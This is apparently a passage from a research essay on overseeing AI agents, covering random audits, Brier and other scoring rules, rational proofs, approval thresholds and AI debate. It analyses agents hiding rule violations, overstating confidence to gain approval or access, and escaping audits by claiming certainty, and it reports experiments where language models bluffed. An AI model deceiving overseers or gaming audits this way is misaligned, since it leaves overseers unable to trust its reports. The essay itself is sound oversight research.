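The most serious objection to spot checks is that the fines may be impossible to collect. A person can't pay more than they own, and a training reward usually has a fixed range. A rare fine may also have no effect on training, however large it is. Suppose a model writes 10,000 reports during training, each hiding one violation, and the overseer judges one random entry per report. The chance that even one report fails is less than 1%. A formula based on average payoffs would count the fine in full, but the fine would almost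 certainly never be imposed during training. It could then affect the model's behaviour only if the model learned about it in some other way, such as from a description, and acted as if that description were true.

One reply is to reduce the gain from lying instead of increasing the fine. The developer can often do either, because the same reward depends on the reported count and the result of the check. Suppose failing the check can reduce the agent's reward by at most 1. If the overseer judges one entry, removing the incentive to lie means reducing the reward by at most about one millionth for each reported violation, or 0.0003 for all 340. The agent would then have no reason to lie, but also very little reason to follow the rule.

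If violations are rare, judging more entries allows a much larger penalty for each reported violation. Suppose the log contains at most 1,000 violations and the overseer judges 1,000 random entries, which takes about 17 hours. An agent that hides all 1,000 violations fails the check with probability 0.61. The developer can therefore cut the reward by about 0.0006 for each reported violation, or 0.61 for all 1,000, without making it profitable to hide any number of them. This penalty is more than 600 times what a single judgement supports. However, the method works only for gains that the developer controls. If an agent wants a clean record for some other reason, changing the reward for the count won't remove its incentive to hide violations.

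A second objection is that overseers may not carry out the audits they promise. If the policy works, audits find nothing, and a busy overseer will be tempted to skip them. Agents that expect this have no reason to stay honest. Di Porto and co-authors use Italian audit data to estimate what a tax authority loses when auditors make their own decisions instead of following a policy the authority committed to in advance.

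Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, proposes that a government put a manager in charge of audits and pay them according to a simple scheme based on publicly observable totals. This works as well as if the government could bind itself completely, and better than if it kept control of the audits and committed itself to the same totals. An auditor also needs enough money to keep its promise. Yim (2009), in *Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees*, calculates the smallest budget an auditor must set aside to deliver a promised audit probability when there are many people to inspect and some of their reports raise red flags.

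Overseers of AI systems can automate part of the spot-checking. A program can draw the entries, withhold a reward until the expert has entered a verdict, and apply the penalty without human approval. It can't make the expert look carefully, so the overseer could mix in some entries with known verdicts and check how many the expert gets right.

Automatic penalties are also easier to believe than drastic ones. A developer would probably hesitate to carry out a threat to retire a valuable model over one false label, especially since the label might be an honest mistake. Evidence from public spending suggests that enforcement matters as much as inspection. *Government Audits* reviews the studies with credible causal evidence and finds that audits mostly help in places like Brazil, where governments have moderate capacity to enforce the rules. Its explanation is that audits achieve little where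 the state can't detect or punish abuse, and also where there is little abuse to find.

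## Can paying for accuracy on one random sample be enough?

The overseer can impose a fine only when an audit contradicts the report, and judging one action almost never contradicts a count. But the overseer can treat the count as a forecast. A count of 300 violations among 1,048,576 actions implies that a random action has about a 0.03% chance of being a violation, and some payment rules make the honest forecast the most profitable.

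### The Brier score

A proper scoring rule sets the payment for a probability report so that the expected payment is highest when the report matches the reporter's true belief. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected payment. Glenn Brier proposed the best-known example in 1950 for judging weather forecasts.

For the log, let q be the share of violations that the agent reports. After receiving the report, the overseer judges one random entry. Let b be 1 if it is a violation and 0 if it isn't. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Brier score pays

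1 − (b − q)².

If the true share is p, then b is 1 with probability p, and the expected payment is

1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The agent's report affects only the last term, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. The agent therefore does best on average only by reporting the truth. If 10% of the entries are violations, an honest agent gets 0.91 on average, and an agent that reports 0% or 20% gets 0.90.

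Squaring the error is essential. If the overseer paid 1 − |b − q| instead, the expected payment would be 1 − p − q(1 − 2p), and any agent with violations in less than half of its log would earn the most on average by reporting none.

This arrangement requires 21 bits from the agent and one judgement from the overseer, with no labels and no commitment to a longer report. It is truthful in expectation but not universally truthful, because an agent that saw the draw before reporting would report 0% or 100%.

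### Rewarding the truth without learning it

An overseer would need far more judgements to estimate the share without the agent's help. By Hoeffding's bound, the share in t random entries differs from the true share by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2tε²). An error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence therefore requires about 18,400 entries, which would take an expert more than 300 hours to judge. Even then, the estimated count could be off by 10,000 violations, whereas an honest agent's count is exact.

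The overseer learns almost nothing about the share from judging a single entry. The agent provides that information, and the judgement only gives it a reason to do so. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) applies this idea to computation and stresses that the party paying for the answer never verifies it. The overseer relies instead on the agent knowing the answer and wanting the reward.

The overseer can't tell who lied from the payments, even by averaging them over many draws. An honest agent whose log is half violations averages 0.75, while an agent with 10% violations that reports none averages 0.90. An agent could earn the full score by breaking the rule every time and saying so. The Brier score rewards accurate reports, so the overseer needs some other way to reward good behaviour.

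### Small lies cost almost nothing

Misstating the share by d costs the agent only d². The random path through subtotals, described in the previous section, catches a lie about h of m entries with probability at least h/m. If failing that check costs the whole reward, the loss grows in proportion to the lie instead of its square:

| Violations hidden | Average loss under the Brier score | Average loss with one random path |
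| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 340 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 | 0.00009 | 0.01 |
| 104,858 (10% of the log) | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The difference matters as soon as the agent has any other reason to look good. Suppose the agent gains g from each violation it hides, and the overseer multiplies the Brier score by F. If it hides h violations, it gains gh and loses Fh²/m², so a small enough lie benefits it unless F is enormous. Its best choice is to hide about gm²/(2F) violations, or all of them if it has fewer than that. Setting F = m·g is enough to deter every lie on the random path, but here the agent would still hide up to half a million violations. To deter it from hiding even one, F would have to be m²·g, or about 1.1 trillion times g.

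Other smooth scoring rules have the same weakness. As Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, explain, every strictly proper score has a convex function G behind it, and the expected loss from reporting q when the truth is p is

G(p) − G(q) − G′(q)(p − q).

This is the vertical distance at p between the curve G and its tangent at q. If G is smooth, this distance grows only quadratically as p moves a small way from q.

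A more sharply curved G does help. The logarithmic score, for example, pays the logarithm of the probability the agent assigned to what the overseer found. If the agent must report at least one violation and payments are scaled to a range of 1, hiding one of 340 violations costs about 110 times as much as under the Brier score, but still only one ten-billionth of the range. Without a minimum report, the range would be infinite, because an agent that reported zero would face an unlimited penalty if the overseer drew a violation. Azar and Micali use the Brier score because its payments are bounded.

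### Rational proofs

In an ordinary interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, who must reject false claims with high probability whatever the prover does. In a rational proof, the prover wants only to maximise a reward. Azar and Micali say that a function f has a one-message rational proof if there is a randomised reward R, quick to compute, such that

E[R(x, f(x))] > E[R(x, y)] for every wrong answer y.

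Their main example is counting how many of the 2^n possible settings of n yes-or-no variables make a logical formula true. Nobody knows a fast way to do this for large n. The prover sends only its answer, a count y. The verifier tosses n coins to choose one setting, checks whether it makes the formula true, and pays the Brier score for the forecast y/2^n. The log is the same problem with n = 20, except that an expert's verdict replaces the formula check.

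A rational proof with one message is enough for every counting problem in the class #P and every yes-or-no problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a large family that extends NP. Ordinary one-message proofs cannot do this unless the hierarchy collapses, which most theorists doubt. With any fixed number of rounds, rational proofs cover exactly the "counting hierarchy", which is larger still. With polynomially many rounds, rational and ordinary proofs cover the same problems, exactly those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

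With a deterministic reward, a one-message protocol could handle only optimisation problems in which the prover submits a solution and the verifier computes its score. Azar and Micali show that this class is strictly smaller, again unless the hierarchy collapses.

The weakness is that the reward gap can be tiny. This gap is the smallest expected loss from a wrong answer, as a share of the largest possible reward. For a formula with 100 variables, the gap in the counting protocol is 4^(−100), or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Azar (2014), in *Super-Efficient Rational Proofs*, argues that a better protocol is unlikely to solve this. Under standard assumptions, ensuring that every wrong answer to such counting problems lowers the expected reward by a fixed amount requires an exponentially large budget.

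Azar's thesis therefore turns to easier problems, for which the verifier needs only logarithmic time and doesn't read the whole input. One building block is the log problem itself, in which the prover reports the share of 1s in a string of n bits, and the verifier looks at one random bit and pays the Brier score. To make every lie cost the prover at least $1,000, Azar multiplies the reward by 1,000n², which would raise the top reward for the log to about $1.1 quadrillion. Complexity theorists still call this budget moderate because it grows polynomially with n.

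The method extends to circuits built from threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. The prover reports how many inputs to the final gate are 1. The verifier picks one of those inputs at random, and the prover makes the same kind of report about the gate that produced it. They repeat this until they reach a bit of the original data. A prover might lie about a lower gate to make an earlier report look accurate, so Azar makes the rewards for the higher gates too small for such a lie to increase the prover's total reward. With d layers of gates, the budget grows as n^(2d). Such circuits with a fixed number of layers can, for example, do integer division.

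### Buying a larger gap with more bits

Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018), in *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, object that an honest prover may earn "only a fraction of a cent more" than a dishonest one. For the log, the agent can enlarge the gap by writing more. Suppose it divides the m entries into blocks of s and reports a count for each block. The overseer draws a block, then an entry within it, and pays the Brier score for that block's share. Hiding one violation misstates a block's share by 1/s, and the overseer draws that block with probability s/m. The average loss is therefore

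(s/m) · (1/s)² = 1/(ms).

With one block, this is 1/m², as before. With a separate label for every entry, it is 1/m.

A conversation between the overseer and the agent achieves the larger gap with far fewer bits. *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable* (Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro, 2024) describes an earlier protocol in which the prover states a result and the two values that produced it. The verifier checks that step, picks one of the two values at random, and asks how the prover got it. When every step is an addition, this is the random path through the log, except that the agent writes each pair of subtotals only when the overseer reaches it. The agent doesn't need to commit to the whole tree, because it has to state both subtotals before it learns which one the overseer will ask about.

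| What the agent reports | Bits sent | Average loss from hiding one violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One total | 21 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ |
| A count for every 1,024 entries | 11,264 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A label for every entry | 1,048,576 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Subtotals along one path, over 20 rounds | 441 | 10⁻⁶ |

The overseer judges one entry in every case. Going from 21 bits to 441 makes the agent lose about a million times as much from the smallest lie, but the agent has to be available for 20 rounds of questions. The previous section showed that no method that judges one entry can do much better at exposing a single false label.

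Campanelli and colleagues designed their protocol to run on ordinary hardware, and it covers any polynomial-time computation. The communication and the verifier's work grow only logarithmically with the size of the data. Part of their motivation is that in one widely used proof system, processing 2^20 items of public data can take a thousand times as long as the main step of the check. Their protocol assumes that the prover cannot break certain cryptography. They also prove that short rational proofs for NP with a reasonably large gap are impossible unless the prover's computing power is limited.

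A second prover can also save bits, if the two provers want the same reward but can't communicate during the protocol. Chen and colleagues start from a protocol with a long message, of which the verifier reads only a few bits. One prover sends just those bits, and the other sends a randomly chosen bit of the full message. The verifier penalises any mismatch. This cuts communication from polynomial to logarithmic but shrinks the gap, because ordinary rewards must be small compared with the penalty. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) uses two provers and the Brier score for problems in NEXP, a class thought to be much harder than those above.

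### Would an agent bother?

A tiny difference in reward may not motivate an agent that must work to find the answer. Under the Brier score, working out the exact share raises the agent's average reward by the variance of its beliefs about that share. If it can already guess the share to within about 0.1 percentage points, the exact answer adds only roughly 0.000001 to its score.

Guessing is even more attractive if the overseer pays for each log. With 340 violations, an agent that reports zero without looking gets 0.9997 on average, and it can do this for thousands of logs in the time an honest agent needs for one. Multiplying all the payments by the same factor doesn't remove this advantage. The overseer can instead subtract from each payment what a report of zero would have earned on the same entry. The subtraction doesn't depend on the agent's report, so truth remains the best answer,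 and the agent that reports zero now gets nothing. But the honest agent gets only 10⁻⁷ on average.

Azar and Micali point out that their theorems apply to any process that outputs whatever maximises its expected reward, whether or not the reward is money, but training only roughly approximates such a process. In the log with 340 violations, a report of zero gets a slightly higher reward than the truth unless the overseer draws a violation. As with the rare fines in the previous section, that draw would probably never come up in a run with a few hundred reports, so training would, if anything, push the model towards reporting zero.

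Larger rewards help offset the effort of reporting accurately and the pull of outside interests, but they don't help with noise, which grows by the same factor. Training software also often rescales rewards to a standard range, which would undo the increase.

Judging more entries and averaging the scores reduces the noise but leaves the expected loss at d². To get a larger gap from a bigger sample, the overseer could pay 1 if the report is within 0.01 of the sample's share and nothing otherwise. With 18,400 judgements, an honest agent would be paid at least 95% of the time, and an agent that misstated the share by more than 0.02 at most 5% of the time. But the overseer would then have a good estimate of the share and would hardly need the report.

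Asking a coarser question is more promising. Suppose the overseer only wants to know whether more than 5% of entries are violations. An agent that answers "more" scores 1 if the judged entry is a violation, and an agent that answers "not more" scores 1/19 if it isn't. If the true share is 10%, the honest answer scores 0.1 on average and the false one about 0.047. The difference of 0.053 is 21 times what the agent would lose under the Brier score by reporting 5% instead of 10%. The difference still shrinks to zero as the true share approaches the threshold, and the overseer learns only one bit. According to Lovén and Tarkoma, Li and colleagues found that a threshold rule of this kind, anchored to prior expectations, works best when information is hard for the agent to acquire.

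Chen and colleagues get a constant gap for questions where a "yes" has a checkable proof. A prover that answers "no" gets 1/2. One that answers "yes" must supply a proof, and gets 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise. For the log, the question could be whether it contains any violation. An agent that knows of a violation loses 1/2 by denying it, however long the log is, and the overseer judges at most one entry.

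The drawback is that an agent with a violation to confess earns twice as much as an agent with none, so an agent might break the rule just to report it. Changing the amounts doesn't solve this. If the overseer never checks "no" answers, a false "no" earns as much as a true one, so an agent that broke the rule has an incentive to confess only if confessing earns more than a true "no".

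## What if the report also decides what the AI may do?

Overseers usually ask for a report to help them make a decision. Suppose a coding agent states the probability that its proposed change to a program will work. If the probability is at least 60%, the overseer lets the agent install the change without review. Once the result is known, the overseer also rewards the agent for the forecast's accuracy, using the Brier score. The agent's report therefore affects two rewards, one for accuracy and one for whatever approval brings, such as credit for a finished task or wider access to the system.

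The second reward can outweigh the first. Misstating a probability by d costs d² under the Brier score. If approval is worth 0.09 on the same scale, an agent that gives its change a 50% chance loses 0.01 by reporting 60% and gains 0.09. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, give the general condition. If approval is worth b and the overseer multiplies the score by η, an agent that has to overstate by d to win approval gains by doing so whenever

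b > ηd².

A heavier weight on accuracy, η, reduces the number of agents that lie, but some are always tempted to. With b = 0.09 and η = 1, agents up to 0.3 below the threshold are tempted. With η = 100, those within 0.03 below it still are.

### Deducting what the decision is worth

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park if rain is unlikely and in a banquet hall otherwise. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so she has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. The mayor can remove that reason by paying her a proper score minus whatever the chosen venue is worth to her. If the hall is worth 50 to her, she gains 50 from the decision and loses 50 in pay, which leaves only the score. Boutilier proves that every payment rule under which honest forecasting is her best choice has this form.

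The forecaster doesn't need to know the mayor's threshold, as long as he promises to deduct the value of whichever venue he picks. Without the deduction, keeping the threshold secret reduces what she gains from exaggerating, but she will still do it if she thinks an honest forecast would probably fall just short. Choosing the venue partly at random has the same limited effect.

For the coding agent, the overseer would deduct 0.09 for every approved change, which requires knowing how much approval is worth to the agent. Suppose the overseer knows only that this value is between 0.08 and 0.09, and always deducts 0.08. The agent may still gain up to 0.01 from approval, which is enough to make it overstate by as much as 0.1. Only agents near the threshold would lie, and there approving and refusing are worth almost the same to the overseer, so the lies do limited harm. A developer who rewards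 approved changes during training knows exactly how large that reward is. But if an agent wants approval because wider access would serve some aim of its own, nobody knows how much to deduct.

Zhou and colleagues tested deductions on language models. Six agents each contributed material, and a coordinator used the two contributions with the highest stated confidence. The researchers fixed each agent's contribution and initial confidence, then asked the agent to report its confidence again under different payoffs. When selection was the only reward, stated confidence rose by 0.218 on average, and 95.8% of eligible agents reported enough confidence to cross the cutoff. Adding a Brier score reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff.

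In a further test, the agents could look up the expected payoff of every possible report. With the Brier score alone, 75.3% crossed the cutoff. Adding a deduction for the value of selection reduced this to 2.1%. A more elaborate scheme, which also deducts the value of the contributions each agent displaces, reduced it to 0.8%. Because a tool did the arithmetic, these results are weaker evidence about how the models would respond to a deduction they had to work out themselves.

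### Options that nobody tries

Even an expert with no stake in the decision can gain by lying, because nobody learns how a rejected option would have turned out. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. Earlier forecasts put the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. A new expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The company pays her for improving on the earlier forecasts, using a quadratic score closely related to the Brier score, and then chooses whichever option looks better.

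If she reports honestly, the company chooses wind. She hasn't improved the forecast for wind, so she earns nothing, and nobody learns whether she was right about solar. If she instead claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company chooses solar, which she believes is the worse option, and her corrected forecast for solar earns her 2/9 on average.

Chen and colleagues credit Othman and Sandholm with noticing this problem and showing that no deterministic way of choosing gives an expert a strict incentive to be truthful about every option. Suppose the company never chooses wind after the expert's best report. Her pay then doesn't depend on what she believes about wind. Another expert who disagreed with her only about wind would have the same best report, so at least one of them would be reporting something she doesn't believe.

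The company can restore the incentive by giving every option some chance and dividing the score by that chance. If option a has a chance R(a), and the forecast for it would score S(a) on average, the expected payment is

Σ R(a) · S(a)/R(a) = Σ S(a).

This is what she would earn if the company could try every option, so she gains nothing by steering the choice. Suppose the company picks the better-looking option with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1:

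| Expert's report | Expected payment from solar | Expected payment from wind | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 0.1 × (0.222/0.1) = 0.222 | 0 | 0.222 |
| "Wind can't make a profit" | 0.9 × (0.222/0.9) = 0.222 | 0.1 × (−0.32/0.1) = −0.32 | −0.098 |

Randomising without the division would not be enough. The lie would then earn about 0.168 and the truth only 0.022.

Chen and colleagues compare the company to an overworked teaching assistant who can mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question the assistant never marks. To make students work equally hard on every question, the assistant has to give each one some chance of being marked and divide the mark by that chance.

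Randomness saved bits in the earlier protocols, but a deterministic protocol could have achieved the same result by using more. Here, a company that is certain to choose solar can't reward the expert for being right about wind, however many bits she writes.

The drawback is that the company sometimes makes a choice it believes is wrong. In this example the harm is small, since choosing solar one time in ten lowers the chance of a profit from 40% to about 39.3%. Installing one in ten of the changes that a coding agent expects to fail would do far more harm. The overseer can make the chance as small as they like, but at one in a million they would have to multiply the score by a million, which brings back the problems with rare, large fines. The agent would probably never receive such a score in training, and it might doubt that the overseer would go through with an obviously bad choice.

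Often the overseer can test an option without choosing it, for instance by running a refused change on a copy of the system. The overseer can then pick refused changes at random to test instead of to install. Zhou and colleagues use a scheme of this kind. It audits every contribution with a known probability, even those the coordinator did not select, and divides the score by that probability. Making audits rarer doesn't change the expected reward, but the reward's variance grows in proportion to one over the audit rate.

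The company can also avoid randomness by offering one expert a share of the profit and asking her only which option to choose. She will name wind, and the company can follow her advice every time. Chen and colleagues show that a suitable reward exists for any decision maker who wants the highest expected value. But the company gives up an honest forecast for the option it rejects, and it can ask only one expert. Her advice may also be bad if she has a stake in the choice that outweighs her share of the profit.

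### A bar above the break-even point

Lovén and Tarkoma study an overseer who cannot deduct anything. The agent knows the probability p that its action will succeed, and reports r. It receives β times a proper score, plus a benefit γ if the overseer approves the action. The overseer controls only q(r), the chance of approval for each report. Under the Brier score, the agent chooses r to maximise

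γ · q(r) − β(r − p)².

The score applies whether or not the overseer approves, so someone has to find out how refused actions would have turned out.

Suppose the overseer's payoff is 2 for a successful action, −3 for a failure and 0 for refusing. If p is the probability of success, approval breaks even when 2p = 3(1 − p), or p = 0.6, so the overseer wants to approve exactly the agents with p above 0.6. But if γ/β, the size of the prize relative to the weight on accuracy, is 0.09, an approval threshold of 0.6 lets in every agent with p above 0.3.

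The overseer could try to limit the distortion by making the chance of approval rise linearly with the report. If q(r) = r, for example, an agent does best to add 0.045 to its true probability (unless that would take it above 1), and the overseer can recover the truth by subtracting 0.045. But this rule approves an agent with a 20% chance of success almost a quarter of the time. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no linear rule is best when perfect sorting is possible. A rule that separates agents just above 0.6 from those just below must make the chance of approval rise steeply somewhere. Agents close enough to the top of that rise will exaggerate to reach it, so the overseer's best rule leads to false reports.

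Their solution is to set the bar where exaggerating costs the break-even agent exactly what approval is worth. They call this the reserve report. Here it satisfies (r₀ − 0.6)² = 0.09, so r₀ = 0.9. An agent then compares the prize of 0.09 with the score it would lose by reporting 0.9:

| True chance of success | Score lost by reporting 0.9 | Best report | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.1600 | 0.50 | Refuse |
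| 0.55 | 0.1225 | 0.55 | Refuse |
| 0.65 | 0.0625 | 0.90 | Approve |
| 0.80 | 0.0100 | 0.90 | Approve |
| 0.95 | No need to report 0.9 | 0.95 | Approve |

Every decision is correct, although all the agents between 0.6 and 0.9 report 0.9. Approval can also rise gradually instead of jumping at the bar. If it follows the curve (r − 0.6)²/0.09, from 0 at a report of 0.6 to 1 at a report of 0.9, the agents will make the same choices.

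The overseer needs to know γ/β, but not how common good and bad agents are. If the true ratio is 0.16, a bar at 0.9 admits agents down to 0.5. If the ratio is 0.04, the penalty for exaggerating enough to clear the same bar is too large for agents between 0.6 and 0.7, and the overseer wrongly refuses them. The right bar also depends on the type of score. For a ratio of 0.04, it should be 0.8 under the Brier score but about 0.73 under the logarithmic score.

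No bar sorts the agents perfectly if the ratio is above (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, because some agents below 0.6 would gain even if approval required them to report 1. A lottery can fix this. If the ratio is 0.25, the overseer can approve a random 64% of the agents that report 1, which reduces the expected prize to 0.16. Only agents above 0.6 then gain by reporting 1, but the overseer turns away 36% of the agents that deserve approval.

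### Truthful reports or correct decisions?

An overseer who uses the report for only one decision may not need it to be true. Lovén and Tarkoma show that if a suitable bar exists, deducting γ for each approval would make the reports truthful but would not improve the decisions.

False reports do cause trouble when someone uses them for a purpose other than approval. Suppose the overseer has approved 100 changes that agents all reported as having a 0.9 chance of success, but the true chances are spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.9. A repair team that takes the reports at face value will prepare for 10 failures and get about 25. The team can learn from experience to expect about 25, but it can't tell from the reports which changes are most likely to fail.

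The reserve also makes the overseer reject some honest agents it ought to approve. An agent with an 80% chance of success that reports 80% falls short of the 0.9 bar. If a developer had trained some of the agents to be honest, the overseer would need a bar of 0.6 for those agents and 0.9 for the others, and might not know which were which. Deducting the value of approval from the agent's reward avoids this problem because a bar of 0.6 is then right for both kinds. The deduction seems the better choice if the overseer has any control over the agent's reward and can estimate the value of approval well enough to set the reserve.

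### Confidence with only a reputation behind it

Many people who use AI systems cannot use a score to reward or penalise them. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models their situation as a two-round game. In each round, an agent learns whether its chance of success at a task is high or low, and claims high or low confidence. The user then either delegates the task for a fee or does it herself, which takes more effort but always succeeds. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails, and the user sees how well it performs only if she delegates. She doesn't know how able the agent is or whether it is honest. The agent's main reason not to overstate its confidence is that a failure in the first round may cost it the second fee.

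Honest reporting is not an equilibrium of this game. If the user expected every agent to be honest, she would attribute a failure after a confident claim to bad luck. A strategic agent could then claim high confidence in a task it would probably fail, collect the fee and keep its reputation.

The researchers put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success, so that any false report would come from the incentives and not from misjudging its own ability. They tried 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on the immediate fee. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and on 98% of the tasks where its chances were good. Where the theory predicts that a strategic agent will always bluff, the model bluffed about 72% of the time. One reason seems to be that it underestimated the user's trust. On average, it put the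 chance that she would delegate after a confident claim at 68% when she was certain to.

The model also inflated its confidence on real multiple-choice mathematics questions, where it had to estimate its own chances. Outside the game, its confidence averaged 0.822 and its accuracy was 0.726, a gap of 0.096. Inside the game, the gap doubled to 0.192. The reports also became less informative, as the difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 0.285 to 0.139. When the model reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 86.8% of the time outside the game and 74.0% inside it.

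Arghal and colleagues calculate that, with the bluffing seen in the first experiment, a user who took every report at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how often the model bluffed could recover only 29% of that loss, because the rest comes from information that the reports no longer contain.

Inflation does no such damage under the reserve rule, because the score penalises a claim of 0.9 enough to deter agents that the overseer should refuse. In the Confidence Game, a confident claim carries no penalty in itself, so agents make it for both good and bad tasks. However, the reserve rule might not suit this model either. The rule only works if good agents exaggerate whenever they benefit from it, and a model that exaggerates too little would miss the threshold.

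### Should the least confident answers be checked first?

Overseers can also use confidence reports to decide where to look for mistakes. For example, if an agent attaches a confidence to every label in its log and the overseer can judge 100 entries, the overseer could start with the least confident labels. *One Human, N Agents* (2026) finds that past a certain level of miscalibration, auditing low-confidence cases is worse than choosing cases at random.

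Suppose, for example, that the agent is unsure about 10% of its labels. If 10% of the unsure labels and 1% of the confident ones are wrong, judging 100 unsure labels reveals 10 errors on average, while judging 100 random labels reveals 1.9. If instead 1% of the unsure labels and 2% of the confident ones are wrong, the unsure labels reveal fewer errors than the random ones, 1 compared with 1.9. Overconfidence alone need not cause this reversal, because an agent that overstates every confidence by the same amount still ranks its labels in the right order.

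The incentives are worse than these averages suggest, because an agent that wants to hide a violation can call the action permitted and claim to be certain. If the overseer always starts with the least confident labels, that label has no chance of being audited, so no fine, however large, can deter the lie. The company choosing between solar and wind had the same problem with forecasts it would certainly never test.

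An overseer can still use a model's stated confidence to help estimate how many labels are wrong. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) group a model's answers by stated confidence, check a random sample from each group, and weight each group's result by its size. The estimate is unbiased even if the confidence figures are badly wrong, because the method uses them only to form the groups. If confidence is at all related to accuracy, the grouping also makes the estimate more precise.

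They tested this by simulating audits of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions on which its true accuracy was 80.54%. With 200 checked answers, the typical error of the estimate was 2.46 percentage points when each group's share of the checks matched its share of the answers. The error rose to 4.56 points when every group received the same number of checks, because too many checks went to small groups and too few to large ones. A plain random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so the gain from using confidence is modest.

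This result is compatible with the warning about low-confidence audits. Auditing the least confident answers is meant to find as many errors as possible, but it leaves the confident answers unchecked. Choi and colleagues instead check some answers at every level of confidence, because they want an accurate estimate of the error rate.

Matching the checks to the size of each group also protects the overseer against a strategic agent, because every label has the same chance of an audit and claiming to be certain doesn't reduce the agent's risk. An overseer who also wants to find errors could split the 100 judgements evenly between the unsure 10% of labels and the confident 90%. Each confident label would then be one-ninth as likely to be audited as an unsure one. It would have to count nine times as much in the estimate, and the fine needed to deter a false confident label would be nine times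 as large as for an unsure one.

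## Does randomness still help when a second AI can point out errors?

A random check will almost certainly miss a single false label among a million. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, a second AI has the job of finding it. The two debaters, here called Alice and Bob, have opposed rewards, so if Alice lies, Bob gains by showing the judge where the lie is.

### Naming one wrong step

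Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no question as the fewest bits a judge must read in the worst case, counting both the input and the debaters' messages. The debate's rules must let the honest side win whatever the other side does.

Their main tool is cross-examination. Suppose the log contains 340 violations and Alice reports 339. Everyone agrees in advance on a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. The circuit takes the correct verdict on every entry, adds them up and outputs whether the total is 339. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob either accepts her list or names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. If Bob names a gate, the judge looks up only its value and its two inputs.

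If every gate on Alice's list were right, the last one would show that 339 is wrong. To defend her number she has to falsify at least one gate, and Bob can name it. If she is honest, Bob has nothing to name. Naming one of s gates takes log₂ s bits and checking it takes three more, so the debate query complexity is at most

log₂(circuit size) + 3.

Adding up the log takes about five gates per entry, for a total of 5 · 2^20. Bob needs 23 bits to name the gate he disputes, and the judge inspects 26 bits. If the disputed gate combines two log entries, two of those 26 bits are verdicts that each take an expert a minute. Alice can reduce this to one verdict by also writing a label for every entry, so that Bob can dispute a single label. This adds 2^20 items to the list, but Bob can still name any item with 23 bits.

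The same method works for much harder questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, where n is the length of the input in bits. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The "/poly" means that the computer also gets a hint of polynomial length, which can depend on the length of the input but not on its contents.

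Irving, Christiano and Amodei had already shown that debates of polynomial length can settle any problem in PSPACE if the judge reads everything and does a polynomial amount of work. To reduce how much the judge must read, Alice also writes out each step of the judge's computation, and Bob names a wrong one. If that computation takes n³ steps on an n-bit input, the judge inspects 63 bits when n = 2^20. In the other direction, a judge who reads a · log₂ n bits can look at only about n^a different positions across all possible debates. The debaters can therefore skip every round the judge would never look at, and the hint can be a table of polynomial size that holds the judge's whole rule.

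If the answer depends on all n input bits, the judge must read more than log₂ n bits, or at least 21 bits for the log. Each bit the judge reads can lead to one of two next positions, so a judge who reads ℓ bits can reach at most 2^ℓ − 1 positions across all possible debates, and these must include all n input bits. Some questions need only this minimum. To settle whether the log contains a violation, the side that answers yes names an entry in 20 bits and the judge reads that entry, for a total of 21 bits.

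### How much could the judge save by tossing coins?

Random fingerprints cut the comparison of two million-bit files to 62 bits, so we might expect coin tosses to shorten debates too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues start from a debate that works with an ordinary judge, then let a randomised judge toss coins to decide which bits to inspect. The debaters toss no coins. For every input and every debate in which at least one side argued honestly, the randomised judge must reach the ordinary judge's verdict with probability at least 2/3.

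If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit log, a randomised judge who hears both debaters must still read at least log₂ n − 3 bits. For each position i, the proof uses two logs that differ only at that position but have different answers. One debater argues as if the first log were real, and the other as if the second were. The transcript could come from either log, so a judge who doesn't look at position i gives the same verdict on both and gets one wrong. A deterministic judge who reads fewer than log₂ n − 3 bits can look at fewer than n/8 positions across all possible runs, and therefore errs in at least 7/16 of these cases. A randomised judge is a random choice among deterministic ones, so its average error is also at least 7/16, which is more than the 1/3 allowed.

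The minimum for the log is 17 bits, so randomness can save at most 9 of the 26 bits needed to settle the exact count. A judge could pick an entry at random instead of reading its address, but would seldom pick the one that matters.

A further theorem limits the saving for any question. If a randomised judge needs q bits and each debater writes k bits, an ordinary judge can manage with fewer than

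q + log₂(2k + n) + 10.

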